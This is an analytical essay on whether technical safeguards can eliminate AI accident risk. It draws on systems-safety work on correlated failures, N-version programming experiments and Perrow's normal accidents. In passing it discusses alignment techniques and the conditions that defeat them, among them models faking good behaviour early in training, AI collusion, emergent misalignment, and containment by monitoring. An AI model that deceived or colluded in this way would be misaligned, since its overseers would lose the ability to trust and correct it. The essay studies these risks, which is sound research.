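# Techno-solutionism in AI safety: can technical safeguards remove all accident risk?

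## The claim that more technology can remove accident risk

Techno-solutionism is the assumption that more or better technology can solve any problem, including one that technology caused. In AI safety, it is the claim that engineers can prevent any accident involving an AI system by adding technical safeguards, such as a filter on the system's output, a second model that monitors the first, or an automatic shutdown. Researchers in systems safety, who study accidents in aviation, nuclear power and software, disagree. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its people and organizations, and usually argue that some risk remains whatever safeguards are added.

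How much the two sides disagree depends on what "remove" means. A risk can become small without ever reaching zero, but it is easy to mistake an argument that some risk will remain for an argument that the risk will stay large.

### From the technological fix to the solutionism trap

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965, according to the historian Sean Johnston in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018). The fullest early statement of the idea is Weinberg's *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), an award speech that became an essay. Weinberg argued that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading many people to behave differently, while an engineering project needs far fewer decisions and its feasibility is easier to judge. So he asked how often technology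 could get round a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes. His examples included nuclear-powered desalination for dry coasts and the intra-uterine device, which takes one decision where the contraceptive pill takes one every day. He borrowed the example closest to accident risk from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who held that a safer car will cut traffic deaths faster, and probably more surely, than a campaign to teach careful driving. On this view, if people insist on driving drunk, engineers should build cars that protect them in a severe crash.

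Weinberg was more open about the limits of technology than his reputation suggests. He wrote that technological solutions to social problems tend to be "incomplete and metastable", stable only until something disturbs them, and tend to replace one social problem with another. His main example was the hydrogen bomb, which he credited with deterring large-scale war. Because the resulting peace was fragile, he proposed civil defence, a further technology, to make it more stable. AI safety raises the same issue of using technical safeguards against the dangers of an earlier technical fix. Weinberg concluded that technology "will never replace social engineering" and mostly provides more time. His original question sounded bolder than this answer, and Johnston, in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (2018), writes that he seemed to imply that technology would soon solve all social problems.

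Half a century later, the writer Evgeny Morozov criticized that kind of optimism in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), subtitled "The Folly of Technological Solutionism". In a passage that the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll quotes in her interview with him, *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, he describes an ideology that recasts politics, health and policing as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". He criticizes how people pick problems, not only tools that fail. He told Schüll that once sensors and smartphones were everywhere, people began to treat inefficiency and ambiguity as defects because they now had the equipment to attack them.

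In 2019 Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues brought the word "solutionism" into machine learning with the phrase "solutionism trap", which Yulu Pi borrows in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*. The trap, which they described in work on fair algorithms, is the failure to notice that the best solution may involve no technology at all. A team that starts from its tool and keeps adding social context to its model never asks whether to build the tool. Selbst and his colleagues thought this approach goes wrong when people contest what the goal means, as they do with fairness, or when the situation is too complex to model. The worry about complexity applies rather well to accidents, but the worry about contested goals applies only weakly, since nearly everyone agrees that a crashed car is a harm.

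Pi extends the term "techno-solutionism" further, to cover three habits of AI safety as a field. Researchers treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as inevitable. They pay too little attention to the companies that fund them. And governments leave AI governance to closed circles of experts. Pi contrasts invitation-only summits with the French AI Action Summit, which drew over 10,000 contributions from citizens, though these mainly reflected European and American perspectives.

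Whether safeguards can remove accident risk is a separate question from whether anyone should build the technology and who gets to decide. A company could eliminate its accident risk and still have built, without consulting anyone, something most people did not want, and a machine that citizens chose in a fair vote could still cause an accident.

### A pan of oil and some Swiss cheese

A pan of oil left unattended on a hot stove is a hazard, a state of a system that can lead to harm. If the oil catches fire and burns the kitchen, that is an accident, an unintended event that causes harm, unless an arsonist set the fire. AI accidents likewise differ from misuse, where a user wants the harm, because nobody who built or ran the system intended it.

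The household has safeguards, which are measures that prevent an accident or limit its harm. A sensor in the stove cuts the heat when the pan gets too hot, and a smoke alarm sounds if the sensor fails. Both are technical safeguards because the hardware provides the protection. The family's rule that nobody leaves the kitchen while the stove is on is also a safeguard, but not a technical one. Relying on several safeguards, so that one can fail without an accident, is called defence in depth. The chance of a fire that remains with all of them in place is the residual risk.

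Each safeguard may fail under certain conditions, called its failure modes. The sensor loses contact under a warped pan, the alarm's battery runs flat, or somebody forgets the rule when the phone rings in the next room. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) takes from the work of James Reason. Each slice is a safeguard, each hole is a failure mode, and an accident gets through only when the holes in every slice line up.

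Several mediocre safeguards can protect better than one good one, but it is easy to count safeguards as separate when they share a weakness. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to an action, says that defence in depth is not "simple duplication" and that the layers should rely on partly independent observations, models and authority. For example, two smoke alarms on the same circuit amount to one layer if both stop working when that circuit loses power.

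### The argument in premises

Written out, the case for removing all accident risk by technical means goes like this:

1. Every accident has a technical cause.
2. Every technical cause has a technical remedy.
3. So enough technical remedies leave no accidents.

Premise 1 is hard to refute on a modest reading, although it looks like the argument's weak point because accidents so often start with tired operators, hurried managers or a ringing phone. This reading requires only that some technical feature of the system, had it been different, would have prevented the accident. That feature need not be the only cause or the deepest one. The fire began because somebody answered the phone, but a better sensor would still have prevented it. Similarly, Weinberg's crash-proof car would save a driver who is still drunk. Pointing to the social causes of accidents is therefore not enough to refute the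 argument. A critic would need a stronger objection, such as accidents in which every part worked as designed and no single feature stands out as the one to fix.

On this modest reading, premise 2 is easy to establish, at least in hindsight, because identifying the feature that would have stopped the fire more or less identifies the remedy. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the step to the conclusion, which changes "each" into "all". The premises establish only that each accident has some remedy that would have prevented it, while the conclusion requires a single collection of remedies, installed together and in advance, that prevents every accident.

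A little notation shows what is missing. Let A(S) be the set of accidents that can happen in a system S. Installing a remedy r produces a different system, S + r, which has its own set of possible accidents, A(S + r). What the premises provide is this:

for every accident a in A(S), there is a remedy r such that a is not in A(S + r).

The conclusion requires this:

there is a finite list of remedies r₁, …, rₙ such that A(S + r₁ + … + rₙ) is empty.

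The first statement does not by itself entail the second. It would if A(S) were finite, any accidents remaining after each addition still had remedies, and every added remedy removed at least one accident without adding new ones. The techno-solutionist would then be right, because a system with fifty possible accidents would need at most fifty remedies.

Each of those conditions could be false. The list of possible accidents may be endless, particularly for a system that meets new situations every day. A remedy may also introduce new accidents. For example, the sensor needs wiring, which can short-circuit and start a fire. Two remedies may interfere, so that the second brings back a risk the first had removed. Many remedies only make an accident rarer, so it stays on the list. Finally, the engineer needs the whole list before any accident happens, while a fire investigator can identify the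 missing remedy after the kitchen has burned.

This doesn't prove the conclusion in line 3 false, but it shows what a defender would have to argue for. The natural defence is to replace that conclusion with a weaker one: the list may never become empty, but with each addition the remaining accidents become less likely, until nobody needs to worry about them.

### Zero, as low as we like, and low enough

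Three conclusions hide in the phrase "remove the risk".

- **Zero risk:** with the right safeguards in place, no accident can happen.
- **Risk as low as we like:** for any level above zero, however small, some set of safeguards brings the risk below it.
- **Risk low enough:** some affordable set of safeguards brings the risk below one particular level, the level that people have good reason to accept.

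In an example from Dung and Mai, ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and an accident requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure makes another's no more likely, the chance of an accident is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. By comparison, a single safeguard that failed a tenth as often would fail one time in a hundred. With n safeguards that each fail one time in ten, the chance of an accident is 0.1ⁿ. So even under assumptions this favorable to techno-solutionism, adding imperfect safeguards can make the risk as low as we like but never zero.

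The optimistic assumption is that the safeguards fail independently. Dung and Mai point out that if all ten always fail together, the chance of an accident stays at one in ten, and nine of them add no protection. They also give a more general reason for doubt, drawn from Cappelen and colleagues. All safety techniques depend on fallible bottlenecks, such as the people who write the safety code and the devices that run it, so no technique can be arbitrarily reliable. If all the safeguards share such a bottleneck, there is a limit to how far they can reduce the risk.

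The three conclusions therefore take different amounts of work to refute. To refute zero risk, a critic needs only one persistent failure mode that can still lead to an accident, however improbable. To refute risk as low as we like, the critic has to find a floor, a level that no further safeguard can get below. To refute risk low enough, the critic has to show that the floor is above the acceptable level, which takes both a number for the floor and a view on how much risk is tolerable. The standard systems-safety reply, that some risk always remains, refutes only zero risk if it stops there. A technology's excellent safety record supports at most risk low enough, so a defender who cites it hasn't established either of the stronger conclusions.

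The acceptable level of risk also depends on how bad the accident would be. For a kitchen fire, ordinary households can reach that level with ordinary equipment. When a catastrophe is possible, as Dung and Mai note, the required level of safety is extremely high. Making the risk acceptably low is then nearly as demanding as making it as low as we like.

### Who holds the strong view

The techno-solutionist is a straw man if nobody believes in zero risk. Morozov has faced this complaint about the self-trackers he mocked, people who log their sleep and meals. Schüll told him that they served "a bit too readily as straw men", since he knew them mainly from media reports. He granted that it was perhaps unfair to judge the movement by its manifestos, but said he was interested in its public discourse. The same caution applies to AI developers, whose published safety policies are manifestos of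 a sort. Their written positions are fairly clear.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* most directly contradicts the strong view when it says that it is likely that "no single intervention" is the solution. The company describes layering defences "such that all of them would need to fail" before an incident occurs, and claims that this will "reduce the odds". It cites as models aerospace and nuclear power, two of the industries from which systems safety draws its cases.

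Google DeepMind's researchers make similarly modest claims about what technology can do on its own. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and want governance to supply the rest. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers severe risks from its most capable models, requires an assessment of residual risk and aims to make that risk low enough to be "acceptable". Google concedes that such assessments often involve some subjective judgement, and it weighs safeguards against their effect on innovation.

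The *International AI Safety Report*, which has an advisory panel from 30 countries and three international bodies, makes a similar argument. Its November 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes layers of protection that run from training, through filters and monitoring, to society's ability to absorb harm, which is not a technical safeguard. It describes current techniques as "all flawed", though much stronger in combination. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, it reports that attackers given ten tries got past the safeguards about half the time. This rate is little guide to how often accidents get through, because attackers search for weaknesses that an accident would expose only by chance.

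Anyone who says these developers claim technology can remove all risk is therefore attacking a straw man. It is less clearly a straw man to say they believe technology can make the risk as low as we like. On the same page where it doubts that any single solution will be enough, OpenAI writes that almost any challenge facing humanity "feels surmountable with a sufficiently capable AGI". That is close to a textbook statement of techno-solutionism, though "almost" and "feels" soften it. Dung and Mai report that alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, long aimed at a single extremely dependable technique. They think the layered approach has since become more prominent.

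Shah and colleagues come closest to a worked-out position on accidents. They treat "mistakes" as a separate category, in which an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when a system running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on these as it does on human mistakes, and they judge severe harm from them much less likely than harm from misuse or misalignment. They call the risk "further reducible" and leave it out of the paper's scope. Their short list of remedies begins with a technological one, making the AI more capable, but the second is to keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, which more technology cannot do.

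Shah and colleagues base their confidence on an analogy with human error, and they admit that the good record there is partly due to their high threshold for "severe". Their category is also narrower than "accident" in the ordinary sense. It leaves out cases where a misaligned system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes, even though the people involved did not intend the harm. They plan two lines of defence against that danger: training the model well, and containing it if the training fails. The second line may lower the risk by less than it appears to if it often fails in the same cases as the first.

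## How much each added safeguard lowers the risk

When one safeguard stands behind another, the chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

To find the chance that a hazard gets past several safeguards, start with the chance that the first one fails. Then multiply by the chance that each later one fails in the cases that got past all the earlier ones. How much an added safeguard lowers the risk therefore depends on the share of those cases it catches, which may be far smaller than the share it catches of hazards in general.

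If the layers fail independently, each layer's failure rate is the same in the cases the other layers miss as it is overall, so the rates can be multiplied, as in Dung and Mai's ten-safeguard example. This rule is very generous, because enough unreliable layers can meet even a strict standard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) puts the usual requirement for airliner flight-control software at one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If one hazard arose every hour, nine independent layers that each failed one time in ten would meet that requirement, as would thirty that each failed half the time.

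If safeguards failed independently, adding enough of them could make the risk from a single hazard "as low as we like", though hazards that recur for years are a separate problem. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, calls results of this kind "little more than mathematical curiosities", because real components rarely, and probably never, fail with complete independence.

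### A shared cause puts a floor under the risk

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safeguards, as when a power cut turns off two smoke alarms on the same circuit. Engineers often quantify this problem with the beta factor (β), the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause that also disables the others.

Suppose the same ten safeguards each fail one time in ten (p = 0.1), and 5% of each one's failures come from a cause that all ten share (β = 0.05).

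1. The shared cause strikes with probability βp = 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or one time in 200. When it does, all ten layers fail together.
2. Each layer also has failures of its own, with probability (1 − β)p = 0.095, and these are independent of the other layers.
3. With n layers, the chance that all of them fail is therefore about βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the first does not depend on n, so adding layers cannot bring the risk below 0.5%.

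| Layers | Risk if failures are independent | Risk if 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.50% |

Layers beyond the third barely reduce the risk. With ten layers, the risk is 50 million times what the product rule predicts, even though only 5% of each layer's failures are shared with the other layers.

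Five percent is also an optimistic assumption. Littlewood cites 1981 figures from Bourne and colleagues in which the beta factor for redundant hardware ranges from 0.07 to 0.4. For layers that fail one time in ten, that would put the floor between 0.7% and 4%. Bourne and colleagues also considered a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than one time in a thousand. To meet that target, each component could fail 18 times in a thousand if failures were independent, but only about five times in a thousand after allowing for common causes. Littlewood calls these data scanty, but they come from real equipment.

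The floor applies only to further safeguards of the same kind. An eleventh safeguard that fails one time in ten and does not share the common cause of failure would lower the floor tenfold, to 0.05%. Similarly, a battery in one of the two smoke alarms would protect the household during a power cut better than eight more alarms on the same circuit.

A techno-solutionist could also try to lower the floor by making every layer more reliable. Whether this works depends on how β changes as the layers improve. Suppose each layer improves from one failure in ten to one in a hundred. If β stays at 5%, the floor drops from 0.5% to 0.05%. But the improvements may remove only failures confined to single layers. Failures from the shared cause would then be as frequent as before, so the floor would stay at 0.5% and β would rise to 50%. Littlewood raises this possibility and finds little hard evidence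 either way.

### Situations that are hard for every layer

Two safeguards can fail together even when nothing connects them, because some situations are hard for both. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, for programs that separate teams write from one specification. Littlewood illustrates it with a computer-controlled airliner. Landing in severe wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in perfect weather, so if one team's program mishandles the landing, the other team's is more likely than usual to mishandle it too.

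Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write which fail on input x. On that particular input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x)², just as the product rule has it. But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, so the risk is an average over all of them:

P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + Var(θ).

Here p is the average failure rate and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. A variance is never negative, so a pair of programs fails more often than the product rule predicts unless every input is equally hard.

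Suppose each safeguard fails 5% of the time in nine out of ten situations and 55% of the time in the tenth, harder one, for an average failure rate of 10%. Two safeguards would both fail 3.25% of the time, whereas multiplying their average failure rates gives 1%. Ten safeguards would all fail about one time in 4,000, whereas multiplying gives one in ten billion, and almost all of those failures would happen in the harder situations.

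Unlike in the beta-factor example, the risk here has no floor. Even in the hard situations, each new layer stops 45% of what reaches it, so the risk keeps falling, but more slowly. Getting it below one in a billion takes 31 layers instead of nine. The risk has a floor only if some situations are certain to defeat every such safeguard, and the floor equals the chance of meeting one of them. Correlated failure alone therefore doesn't refute "risk as low as we like". A critic also has to argue that some situations would defeat every safeguard anyone could add.

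The critic could instead argue that engineers run out of new kinds of safeguard. Suppose the first safeguard stops half of the hazards that reach it, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, because each new one overlaps more with the earlier ones. Even with an unlimited number of safeguards, about 29% of the hazards would get through, although every safeguard stops some.

The size of the effect in a real system is hard to determine. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes Eckhardt and Lee's model as essentially conceptual, because everything depends on the variance, which engineers have difficulty estimating.

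Eckhardt and Lee's teams were free to work as they liked, and any differences between their programs arose by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens when the designs differ on purpose. With two methods, A and B, the variance gives way to a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B:

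P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the covariance between two safeguards' failures is negative, they fail together less often than the product rule predicts. For example, if half of all kitchen fires smoulder and the other half burn with little smoke, a heat alarm might miss 18% of the smouldering fires and 2% of the others, while a smoke alarm does the reverse. Each alarm misses 10% of fires overall, so the product rule predicts that both will miss 1%. But if their misses are independent within each kind of fire, both miss only 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%. If each alarm caught every fire that the other missed, they would never fail together. Safeguards with different designs can therefore, in principle, eliminate joint failures, which imperfect safeguards that fail independently cannot do.

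Littlewood doubts that the covariance will often be negative in practice. He argues that deliberately different designs should still do better than two samples of the same design, other things being equal. But other things may not be equal. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which is itself an important defence against errors in the requirements. Up to 2001 there were no reports of a catastrophe caused by a software design fault in a safety-critical system with diverse versions. Littlewood and colleagues treat this as weak evidence for diversity, since nobody knows how well single versions developed with the same effort would have done.

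### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the early 1980s, engineers had high hopes for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system adopts the majority answer. Some proponents thought voting would make up for less reliable versions, and someone even suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. These hopes depended on the versions failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

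Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, which they estimated was equal to about twenty years of use, and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

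Individually, the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so local teaching does not explain them. People working alone might easily make the same mistakes. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact mathematics this makes no difference, but at the computer's limited precision it gave wrong answers in borderline cases. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

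The experiment annoyed the proponents of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them in print, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics had four main complaints:

- **Different results elsewhere.** The critics said that their own later experiment had found almost no identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that it had not tested independence. Its authors had counted identical faults in the code, while a voting system is in trouble whenever versions fail on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that.
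- **Casual programming.** The critics blamed the lack of a rigorous development process. Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates.
- **Too little testing.** Two hundred tests would not do for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson agreed, but said that these tests were only an entry check, after the students' own testing. A later study by Shimeall and Leveson, with eight program versions, found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind joint failures.
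- **Small scale and student programmers.** Both were true, and both were equally true of the critics' experiments. Knight and Leveson thought that their short specification had left more room for diversity than the 64-page one used at UCLA, which prescribed many of the algorithms.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger case in this exchange, although they cannot rule out that a stricter process would have produced fewer shared faults. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not help much, but two of the three were defending their own experiment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study, is more persuasive. It used twenty programs from four universities and had one of the critics on its team, and it also found that failures were not independent.

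Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for one small application, and wrote that N-version programming might still reach the required reliability with more versions. In their experiment, the average single program failed about 700 times in a million and the average vote of three failed about 40 times, so the two extra programs removed 94% of the failures. If failures had been independent, as the product rule assumes, the vote would have failed about once in a million, judging by the published failure counts. The actual risk was therefore roughly forty times as high as the rule predicts. A vote of three fails when two versions do, so it is a weaker arrangement than a stack that fails only when every layer does.

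The software researcher Les Hatton later argued that using several versions of a program can usefully improve reliability even though the versions do not fail independently, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). This is compatible with Knight and Leveson's findings. They questioned whether the money for the extra versions would achieve more if spent on better testing or mathematical verification.

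### The experiment again, with AI programmers

AI has made it cheap to write extra versions of a program, which weakens the objection that they cost too much. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used the original specification, five agent systems running 23 models, and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry check of 200 tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

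More than half of the 48 programs never failed. The others still failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. The main cause was an error in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents, so a developer who varied the language or the agent could easily have ended up with the same bug twice.

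Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. Average failures fell from 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a group of three. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

That average is high largely because of one program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all the failures in the experiment. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times, much closer to 131. Voting is very effective against this sort of outlier, and no group of three failed more than 419 times. It is much less effective when two members of a group share a mistake, so nearly a third of the groups still failed on some inputs.

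*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test than a missile program from the 1980s. It covers 224 programming problems, with programs written by twelve language models in five programming languages. Voting among three programs delivered 43% of the reliability improvement expected if failures were independent, and voting among five delivered 44%. The share of problems solved without any error rose from 88% for one program to 90% for three and 91% for five.

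When all the programs in a group came from the same model, voting delivered only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Using different models helped more, and the least correlated pair came from two different companies. Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This limits the safety benefit, because a second opinion would be most useful in unusual conditions.

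These percentages may not hold for other models or problems. Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that were too easy or too hard for most models, and many of their twelve models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, which is encouraging for combining models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

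Both experiments are about writing programs, which is a different job from monitoring another model. Their numbers therefore do not apply to monitoring, but I expect the warning about copies to apply.

 A developer who uses one copy of a model to check another is relying on the pairing that did worst in the coding experiments.

### Seven alignment techniques and what defeats them

A program has a correct answer to check it against. The catastrophes that alignment techniques are supposed to prevent have not happened, so there is no record of which techniques fail together, and Dung and Mai had to reason about it instead. They took seven techniques:

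- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's outputs, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI system does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will generalize beyond its supervisor's mistakes.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
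- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and adjust it.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and the combined result trains a stronger system.

The paper also lists seven conditions under which a safety technique might fail. The technique may cost more than developers will pay. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or AI systems may collude. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make it misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing one. Finally, a model may apply what it learned in training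 to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the table, a cross marks a condition that Dung and Mai think could defeat the technique, and a question mark means they were unsure.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
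| Weak-to-strong | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | – | – | ✗ | – | – | – | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | – | – | – | – | – | ✗ |

The first three techniques have nearly identical rows. They are cheap because they fit the way companies already train models, but Dung and Mai trace most of their shared weaknesses to that same training process. If a company uses all three, one problem could therefore make them fail together. The techniques with the fewest crosses tend to be expensive, and a company racing its competitors is unlikely to pay for them, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might.

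The paper's preferred affordable pair is debate and representation engineering. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss, and representation engineering still works under most of the conditions that make debate fail. Only bad generalization makes both fail. Going by the table alone, representation engineering and Scientist AI are an even better pair, because no listed condition makes both fail. But Scientist AI is still a proposal, and its high cost may mean that nobody builds it.

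Dung and Mai also conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different cases. For example, suppose the first layer fails 10% of the time. One candidate for the second layer fails only 5% of the time, but always in cases where the first layer has failed too. Another fails 20% of the time, independently of the first layer. The overall risk is 5% with the more reliable candidate and 2% with the less reliable one.

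The table is much weaker support for their more worrying conclusion, that catastrophic risk may be much higher than it seems. A cross means that a technique could fail under some condition. Calculating a joint risk also requires knowing how likely the condition is and how often the technique would fail if it arose, and the table gives neither number. If a condition has a 1% chance of arising and two techniques each independently fail half the time when it does, it contributes 0.25% to the risk that both fail. If the condition is certain to arise, it contributes 25%, but the table would show the same crosses.

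The choice of rows and columns also matters. Dung and Mai deliberately picked failure modes that many techniques might share and left out those specific to one technique, so some overlap was likely from the start. Three of the seven rows are also closely related. The cost column differs from the others because a technique that nobody can afford is never installed, so it cannot fail in use.

Some of the table's entries also conflict with the text. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also count capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but put a question mark in the table. They call the analysis exploratory and ask readers to treat its conclusions with care, so these inconsistencies do not discredit it, but changing a few entries could alter which pairs look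 best.

The table's largest gap is that it covers only techniques that shape the model itself. It omits monitoring and other controls meant to limit the harm when a model turns out to be misaligned, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently from those techniques. The table therefore does not show how often containment would fail in the same cases as training, and Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind rely on both as lines of defence. Researchers could start to measure this by testing both against the same simulated hazards and counting the cases that get past both. That count could reveal a strong correlation, but it could not establish that the two fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that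 no experiment could establish this.

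## Accidents that arise from how the parts interact

Engineers can estimate how often a known hazard will get past a known set of safeguards by multiplying failure rates and correcting for shared causes. This method does not cover hazards that nobody has listed, such as an interaction no designer considered between two small faults and a safety device. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents of this kind no matter what safeguards their owners add, and that adding warnings and safeguards may even cause new accidents.

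### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's argument uses two properties of systems. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor quickly understand. A chemical plant is complex in this sense because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in one stage can appear in the other. An assembly line is "linear", the opposite of complex, because a breakdown in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

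The second property is tight coupling, where one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little time or slack to intervene. The steps have to happen in a fixed order, and designers have to build in any spare capacity beforehand. A university is loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over an absent teacher's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision a month later.

Perrow put the two properties on a chart, with examples such as these:

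| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow thought the systems at the top right would have accidents whatever anyone did. His later summary of the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, starts from the premise that nothing people design, build or run is perfect, so equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail sometimes. In a complex system, two or more small failures can combine in a way nobody planned for, bypass the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone has worked out what is happening.

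Nobody can plan for every combination of parts in a large system. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and about 3.9 million groups of four. Adding a safeguard as the 101st part creates 100 new pairs and 161,700 new groups of four. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but there are too many for engineers to study one at a time to find the few that are not.

Perrow called the result a "normal" accident, or system accident, because it is a built-in property of the system, not because it is common. He thought that ordinary accidents, in which a part fails with predictable consequences, are vastly more frequent and could be prevented.

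Perrow argued that better management would not solve the problem either, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of organization. Tightly coupled systems need fast, centralized decisions, while complex systems need decisions by the people closest to the equipment, who are the only ones likely to make sense of a strange combination of small faults. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, and concluded that society should abandon some systems with catastrophic potential, shrink others, and rebuild the rest to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

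### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators carried heat away from the reactor, so the pressure in the reactor's cooling system began to rise. Within seconds a relief valve opened to let the pressure out and the reactor shut itself down, both as designed. A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, however, and the backup water supply did not arrive. As NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) records, both backup lines were out of service because their valves were closed. (The NRC is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)

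After about 13 seconds, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. The light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, because it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had moved. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

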